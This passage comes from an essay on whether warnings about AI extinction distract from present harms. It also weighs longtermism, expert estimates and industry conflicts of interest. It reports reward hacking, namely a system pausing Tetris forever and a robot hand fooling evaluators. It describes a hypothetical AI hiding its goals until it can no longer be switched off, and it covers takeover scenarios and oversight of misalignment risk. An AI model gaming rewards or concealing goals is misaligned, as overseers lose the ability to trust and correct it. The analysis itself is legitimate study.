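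To show what such talks leave out, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers on large AI models. They sorted the harms and risks into 14 categories and mapped them to effects on individuals, society and the living environment. Many of the papers covered bias and discrimination. The review is good evidence that researchers had documented these problems, so governments could have known about them. It doesn't measure how much time or legislation governments gave to each kind of risk, and the claim about agendas rests on the authors' reading of the two processes.

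That reading is fair, at least for the summit. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) defends this division of labour by pointing out that climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. The defence is reasonable as long as the other bodies get the staff and political backing to do their part, and one summit's choice of topics can't guarantee that.

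United States policy in 2023 gave less support to the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Häggström, like Swoboda and colleagues, relies on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who looked for signs of distraction in policy, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, funding, and parallels with environmentalism. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit, addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Members of Congress had also introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights and deepfakes, though these are weaker evidence because bills are easy to introduce.

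Grunewald's search data are more mixed than his overall conclusion. He estimated how searches for other topics changed with searches for existential risk, controlling for general interest in AI. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most of the other estimates were indistinguishable from zero. AI ethics advocates such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings of spring 2023 than before.

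The parallel with environmentalism adds little, because few environmentalists who worry about birds or air pollution dismiss climate change, whereas many critics of AI dismiss the risk of extinction. All the other measures are confounded by the growing interest in every AI topic around the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Attention to present harms could have risen even if talk of extinction held it back. Häggström accepts that such confounders rule out strong conclusions about cause, though he thinks the results point to a substantial net gain for AI ethics.

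Events in autumn 2026 raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Center for AI Safety (September 2026) described in *AISN #81* how public attention to AI risk surged in September after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over present harms. Tech Policy Press (October 2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* their allegations that ChatGPT had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

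The surge of fear about extinction clearly didn't stop state officials from acting on injuries to ChatGPT's users. But Florida had filed a similar suit in June, before the surge, and lawsuits of this size take time to prepare. Protecting consumers is also part of an attorney general's ordinary work. A legislature choosing between bills might have acted differently, and we can't observe what officials would have done in autumn 2026 without the surge.

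Concerns about extinction and present harms can share a legal basis. On 12 November, Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, and other non-profits asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They relied on California's law against unfair business practices and quoted company leaders' warnings about the threat to humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026).

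### Money and staff

Grants are easier to count than attention, and the grants Grunewald found don't suggest that work on present harms was losing money. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also studies present harms, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on the present effects of AI, but didn't say when they would spend it.

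These grants went to a few well-known organisations, and foundations often make decisions months before they announce them. The figures make a sudden collapse in funding implausible, but they can't show whether there was a slower shift over the following years. Grunewald has no comparable data on staff. A young researcher who chooses AI safety isn't available to study biased algorithms, but might otherwise have gone into another field.

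A commentary on *AI and the falling sky* in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* questions whether the AI risks that get the most attention also get the most money. It argues that existential risk seems to dominate the conversation but gets no priority over other AI risks when society allocates resources, and that warnings of extinction often don't lead to action because people see it as remote. If so, Jecker and colleagues could be right that existential risk draws attention away from present harms but wrong that it draws funding away. The commentary recommends using public interest in extinction to interest people in AI ethics as a whole, which would be a deliberate use of the spillover Häggström describes.

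### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues draw on popular writing, such as the 2023 *Nature* editorial, to state the distraction argument as two premises and a conclusion. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from real harms caused by AI today. The conclusion follows logically, so a critic has to reject at least one premise.

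Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent, but they were already rich and powerful, and industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the risks of their products.

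The replies about companies and politicians depend on particular cases. In February 2024 Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Swoboda and colleagues take this as evidence that companies care about immediate harms to their brands. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

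The California case is good evidence against the fourth effect, at least in that state. The Google case is weaker evidence, since a company will rush to fix an error that embarrasses it in front of millions. Jecker and colleagues worry more about people whom AI harms quietly, such as a patient who gets worse advice and never finds out. A company's efforts to protect its brand won't help those people much.

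Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise. They argue that attention and resources aren't always zero-sum, and that rules for present harms may also reduce existential risk. Part of their evidence is Grunewald's analysis, so that part isn't independent support. They concede that there could be "some" distraction. For example, someone worried about present harms might give priority to removing bias and abuse from training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that ineffective. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, which seems right for the strong version. Their criticism doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which concern about extinction takes some time and money that present harms would otherwise have received.

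### Present harms that add up

So far, everyone in this dispute has treated existential risk and present harms as separate things that may compete. Jecker and colleagues list them in separate rows of their table, but they also write that misinformation can worsen climate change and pandemics, which they count as existential risks.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) develops this thought into a theory. People usually picture a *decisive* catastrophe, a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* catastrophe would build up through smaller disruptions that weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

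Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI-made propaganda has left people unable to agree on basic facts, surveillance has worn down trust in government, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices give hackers a way into critical systems. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow, and governments struggling with crises at home fail to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society not already weakened by these earlier harms might have survived the same attack.

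One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has carried on. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This only partly answers the objection, because COVID-19 showed that a crisis can spread across the world, not that the world would fail to recover. Kasirzadeh also accepts that accumulated risks are hard to track and model, and calls for computer simulations to test whether they could lead to catastrophe. For now, this route to catastrophe is plausible, but there is no estimate of its probability.

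If the theory is right, some work on present harms, such as protecting power grids from AI-driven attacks or limiting mass surveillance, is also work on existential risk. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, along with a network of bodies that watch for smaller harms building up, much as financial regulators watch for weaknesses across the banking system. Governments would still have to divide money between the two approaches.

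The theory gives stronger reason to address some present harms than others. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications, and a funder who cared only about collapse would favour the ones that do. Racial bias in diagnosis, such as the bias in the GPT-4 test Jecker and colleagues cite, is unfair to the patient even if it brings civilisation no closer to collapse.

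## Does the case for AI extinction risk rest on longtermism, distant dates or industry's word?

If the danger of extinction is large enough, it could be worth discussing even if that takes some attention from present harms. Jecker and colleagues doubt that anyone has shown that it is. They suspect that the alarm depends on longtermism, a disputed moral theory, on events far in the future, and on the word of companies that profit from AI. AI safety writers don't seem to have responded to the article by name, so their replies address the general argument, which many other critics also make.

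### Longtermism and its critics

Jecker and colleagues quote Toby Ord's defence of longtermism, in which he argues that risking humanity's future for a present advantage favours "a tiny minority of humans over the overwhelming majority yet to be born". They reply that any theory that tells people to maximise a total can justify unethical means to a distant goal, a danger that Law and colleagues also describe. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of what could end humanity, notes a similar worry about pre-emptive military action and authoritarian rule, and cites Bostrom among those who have raised it.

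In *A Sleight of Hand*, a commentary on the article, Tumilty (2024) calls the calculation "a nifty trick" because it lets uncertain benefits for an unlimited number of future people outweigh concrete harms to people now. Suppose a quadrillion people could live in the future. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save a million lives on average, but nobody could check whether the true reduction was one in a billion or zero. Tumilty adds that the answer often suits longtermists' status, power and profit. That might explain why longtermism is popular among technology billionaires, but it doesn't show that the theory is wrong.

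Jecker and colleagues also object that people who never exist are not wronged. This resembles a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. If that is right, the quadrillion unborn people don't count, and most of the longtermist case fails. But extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time, and they would be wronged.

AI safety writers who want to avoid the dispute about future people start from those deaths. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley concede that the longtermist argument "overshoots", because following it would require governments to impose extreme costs on the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They argue instead that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on prevention, even if future generations do not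 matter at all.

Their calculation begins with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

That is about 1.85% per decade if spread evenly over ten decades. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population they round up to 9 billion. After allowing for people who would die of something else first, they conclude that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years. This is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

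AI accounts for more than half of the total, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three. Ord's 10% also covers any permanent loss of humanity's potential, including outcomes that might leave most people alive, but the calculation counts all of it as mass death. Shulman and Thornley's argument drops longtermist values but still uses a leading longtermist's probabilities, so a reader who distrusts Ord's judgement has little reason to accept the 1%.

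### Counting only the living

The same reasoning works with rounder numbers. About 8 billion people are alive today. If a programme cuts the risk that they will all die in an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents 8 million deaths on average:

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000

That sum counts no future people at all. However, the 0.1 is made up, and everything depends on it. Here is what happens if an imaginary programme costs $10 billion and the reduction is smaller:

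| Cut in risk (percentage points) | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,000,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.001 | 80,000 | $125,000 |
| 0.00001 | 800 | $12.5 million |

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, whom Jecker and colleagues quote, mocks effective altruists by asking why anyone would invest in malaria nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that about $5,000 spent on nets could save a life. The imaginary programme saves four times as many lives per dollar as nets if it cuts extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, but nets save 25 times as many as the programme if the cut is 0.001 points. If the risk was only one in 100,000 to begin with, no programme could cut it by 0.1 points.

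The sum also assumes that the catastrophe would come within the lifetimes of people alive today. If it is eighty years away, most of them will have died of other causes first. A case based only on people alive today therefore requires the danger to be fairly near as well as fairly likely, whereas the longtermist case does not.

Counting only people alive today can even favour building advanced AI quickly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building an AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive will die anyway, and such an AI might greatly extend their lives, so Bostrom finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In the simplest model, launching the AI raises average life expectancy even if the risk of catastrophe is as high as 97%, though that model ignores how the gains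 and losses would be distributed. In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom cautions that it omits other important factors and does not analyse how to minimise existential risk.

This result is uncomfortable for Jecker and colleagues, who set aside people who will never exist and want more weight given to AI's very large possible benefits. Together, these positions partly support Bostrom's conclusion. They could still object that it is unfair, because the people who gain from a longer life may not be the ones who agreed to the gamble.

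In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds Bostrom's case for developing AI quickly abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, writes about the danger as a threat to his chance of reaching 65, so this worry about extinction does not depend on longtermism.

### How soon and how likely

The press release for the article calls AI catastrophes "distant-future disasters". The article's evidence on timing is a judgement by Bostrom and Ćirković that AI was "not an ongoing or imminent global catastrophic risk". They published it in 2008, fifteen years before GPT-4, so it is a poor guide to what either of them would have said in 2024. Even then, they went on in the same sentence to describe AI that surpasses the human brain as one of the main challenges to humanity's future.

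Jecker and colleagues also quote the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky to show that forecasts of AI catastrophe cannot draw on empirical evidence. But in that passage Yudkowsky argues that nobody can assign AI catastrophe a *small* probability, as astronomers can for asteroid strikes, because we have neither the statistics nor a confirmed model that would rule disaster out. Missing data is a reason to distrust low estimates as well as high ones.

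Ord's figures conflict with the article's assumption that other existential risks are at least as likely as the one from AI. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century, a hundredth of his figure for AI, because humanity would probably recover eventually even from a terrible war. Jecker and colleagues needn't accept Ord's numbers, but they offer none of their own. Their assumption is easier to defend for disasters that kill a great many people without ending civilisation.

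"AI and the Falling Sky" makes a similar assumption about benefits, with better reason, since AI has already helped to discover drugs. But comparing likelihoods isn't enough to decide between speed and caution. Society can usually still get a delayed benefit later, though too late for some patients, whereas extinction would rule out all future benefits.

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, so people can take a danger seriously without thinking it probable. Emergency doctors apply this principle when they treat many false alarms as possible heart attacks, because missing a real one is so much worse. Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather would damage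 its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman found that the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude standard for AI. A 5% risk of extinction would be 500,000 times higher. Price considers the objection that, under this principle, any sufficiently dreadful story would be grounds for halting everything, however far-fetched it was. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny.

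Price was criticizing the *Nature* editorial, which dismissed such fears as scaremongering. Jecker and colleagues say existential risk deserves to be taken seriously, so they already meet the principle's low bar. They mostly dispute how many researchers or dollars the risk should get beyond that, which the principle doesn't settle.

### What experts believe

Experts' estimates are often high, but they vary enormously. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. The survey's combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2059 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In an earlier survey, researchers' answers had changed implausibly with small differences in question wording. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential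 Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in AI, and 111 answered. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, and 42% thought AI that does science better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about. So at least a fifth agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated, which is close to what Jecker and colleagues think.

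The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts. Field takes this as a reason to explain the basics better, but people who are already worried may also read more about the subject. The response rate was 10%, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme to which Field belonged, so the percentages may not represent the wider profession.

More recent warnings concern the next few years rather than the distant future. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia (November 2026) in *'Sock puppets'*. This is one expert's judgement, and a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

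METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was calmer about current systems. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended goals. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, the main reason for thinking the risk is low will disappear as models improve.

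### Reasons to expect survival

Richards and three co-authors argue in detail for a low estimate in *Noema*. They accept that a superintelligent AI could cause extinction. But they say species have wiped out others by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment, and that superior intelligence was not the deciding factor. AI does not compete with people for resources, they argue, because people supply its electricity, chips and data centres. It could do without people only if mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making were all automated, and robotics is developing much more slowly than software. They think a superintelligence would recognise its dependence and try to keep humanity alive.

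Each step towards full automation, and any attempt to put AI in charge of weapons of mass destruction, would also give people a chance to intervene. Richards and co-authors call these steps checkpoints. They think watching for them, and working on present problems such as manipulation by chatbots, would do more good than planning for a hypothetical superintelligence.

Shulman and Thornley's account of how AI could go wrong challenges the idea of checkpoints. Developers train AI by rewarding it, and systems sometimes earn the reward in ways nobody wanted. One system paused *Tetris* forever to avoid losing, and a robot hand exploited the camera angle to fool human evaluators into thinking it had completed its task. A much more capable system might learn to behave well while people could still switch it off, and conceal its real goal until they no longer could. Its dependence on humans would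 then give it a reason to wait, and people might pass every checkpoint without noticing anything wrong. The *Tetris* case shows that AI can pursue the wrong thing, but that falls far short of plotting against humanity.

Richards and co-authors also compare fear of AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs every other concern. This objection is sound against anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but it doesn't apply to a calculation based on 8 billion lives, because the expected loss becomes small when the probability is small enough.

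"AI and the Falling Sky" concludes that some research on extinction is worthwhile but that it shouldn't be a global priority. How much this rules out depends on what "global priority" means. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), who also question the Statement on AI Risk, take "global priorities" to mean the world's most important and urgent problems, though they grant that recent advances may have made a rogue AI more likely. Someone could agree that extinction risk isn't one of those problems and still support a well-funded research programme on it.

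Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) sharply criticize the academic case for AI existential risk. Their review covers 81 peer-reviewed papers, drawn from a September 2024 search of two large databases of scholarly journals. Many of the papers compared AI with humans as if the two were rivals, and a considerable proportion linked loss of control to machine consciousness or similar inner states without explaining how these would arise. The papers often moved from AI to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, without defining the term properly.

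Bareis and colleagues are especially critical of the calculated probabilities and dates that were widespread in the papers. They argue that such figures make guesswork look precise and turn authors into "experts" on the future. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, energy or politics on which AI depends. One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and falling research productivity make runaway growth in machine intelligence unlikely.

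These criticisms also apply to the present-lives sum, which is only as reliable as the probability put into it. But Bareis and colleagues go further and call the scenarios "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise. A review can show that many arguments for a conclusion are weak, but the conclusion may still be true. Their search also missed work published outside the two databases or after September 2024, and they acknowledge that the databases don't cover every scientific view.

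### Industry's word

Jecker and colleagues argue that the public shouldn't rely on AI companies for ethical guidance, because the companies profit from AI and so have a conflict of interest. Such a conflict exists when a secondary interest, such as money, tends to distort someone's judgement about a primary one, such as public safety. They add that the conflict needn't be financial or conscious, as people in rich Western companies may notice the concerns of their own societies first.

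Two of the article's statistics here are shaky. Jecker and colleagues write that most of the 84 documents in the 2019 survey of AI principles came from the technology industry. According to the survey, private companies issued 19 of them and government agencies 18, so companies were the largest group but well short of a majority. The article also cites Stanford University's AI Index for the claim that authors with industry affiliations produced 71% more publications on AI ethics than academics "year over year" between 2014 and 2022. The figure appears to come from the Index's 2022 edition, which reported that industry researchers contributed 71% more papers to ethics conferences than they had the year before. That compares industry's output with its own previous year, so it doesn't show whether industry published more than academics.

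Those conferences deal mostly with fairness and transparency. If industry's growing share of the papers is a reason for suspicion, it is a reason to suspect research on present harms at least as much as warnings of extinction.

It is also unclear whether financial interest leads AI companies to exaggerate the risk or play it down. Bareis and colleagues argue that companies talk up all-powerful AI to raise their own value and keep everyone's attention. Tumilty likewise thinks that talk of extinction makes the technology sound more capable than it is, while problems that would slow development go unmentioned. But Swoboda and colleagues raise the precedent of tobacco and energy firms, which played down the dangers of their products. AI companies may advertise the power of future AI while reassuring customers about the model on sale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the sceptical *Noema* essay,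 is a vice president at Google, so being paid by the industry doesn't reliably lead people to warn of extinction.

The case for concern doesn't depend on what AI companies say, and many of the warnings come from people who don't work for one. Yoshua Bengio is an academic, as is Stuart Russell of Berkeley, whom Price names as a leading voice. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and has spoken about the dangers since, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to warn of them. This doesn't make them neutral, because researchers care about their reputations and their fields, and technology money supports some of the organisations that study the risk. Jecker and colleagues report that Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute.

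In *Existential risk and the justice turn in bioethics*, another commentary on the article, Corsico (2024) writes that "who argues what" has some relevance, and that readers are entitled to know about circumstances that play a significant role in someone's argument. Journals require authors to declare conflicts of interest for this reason, but they also often keep authors and reviewers anonymous to each other.

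Both practices make sense, for different kinds of claim. Anyone can check Shulman and Thornley's multiplication without knowing who pays them, but outsiders have to take much of a company's account of its own private tests on trust. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In that case, the conflict of interest was a reason to doubt the company's claim that the risk was *low*.

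Jecker and colleagues replied to their commentators in December 2024 in a two-page paper, *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)*. They agree with many of the commentators' points and say these raised concerns they had not considered. They focus on the tension between existential risk and present justice, which Corsico sees as part of a wider shift towards justice within bioethics.
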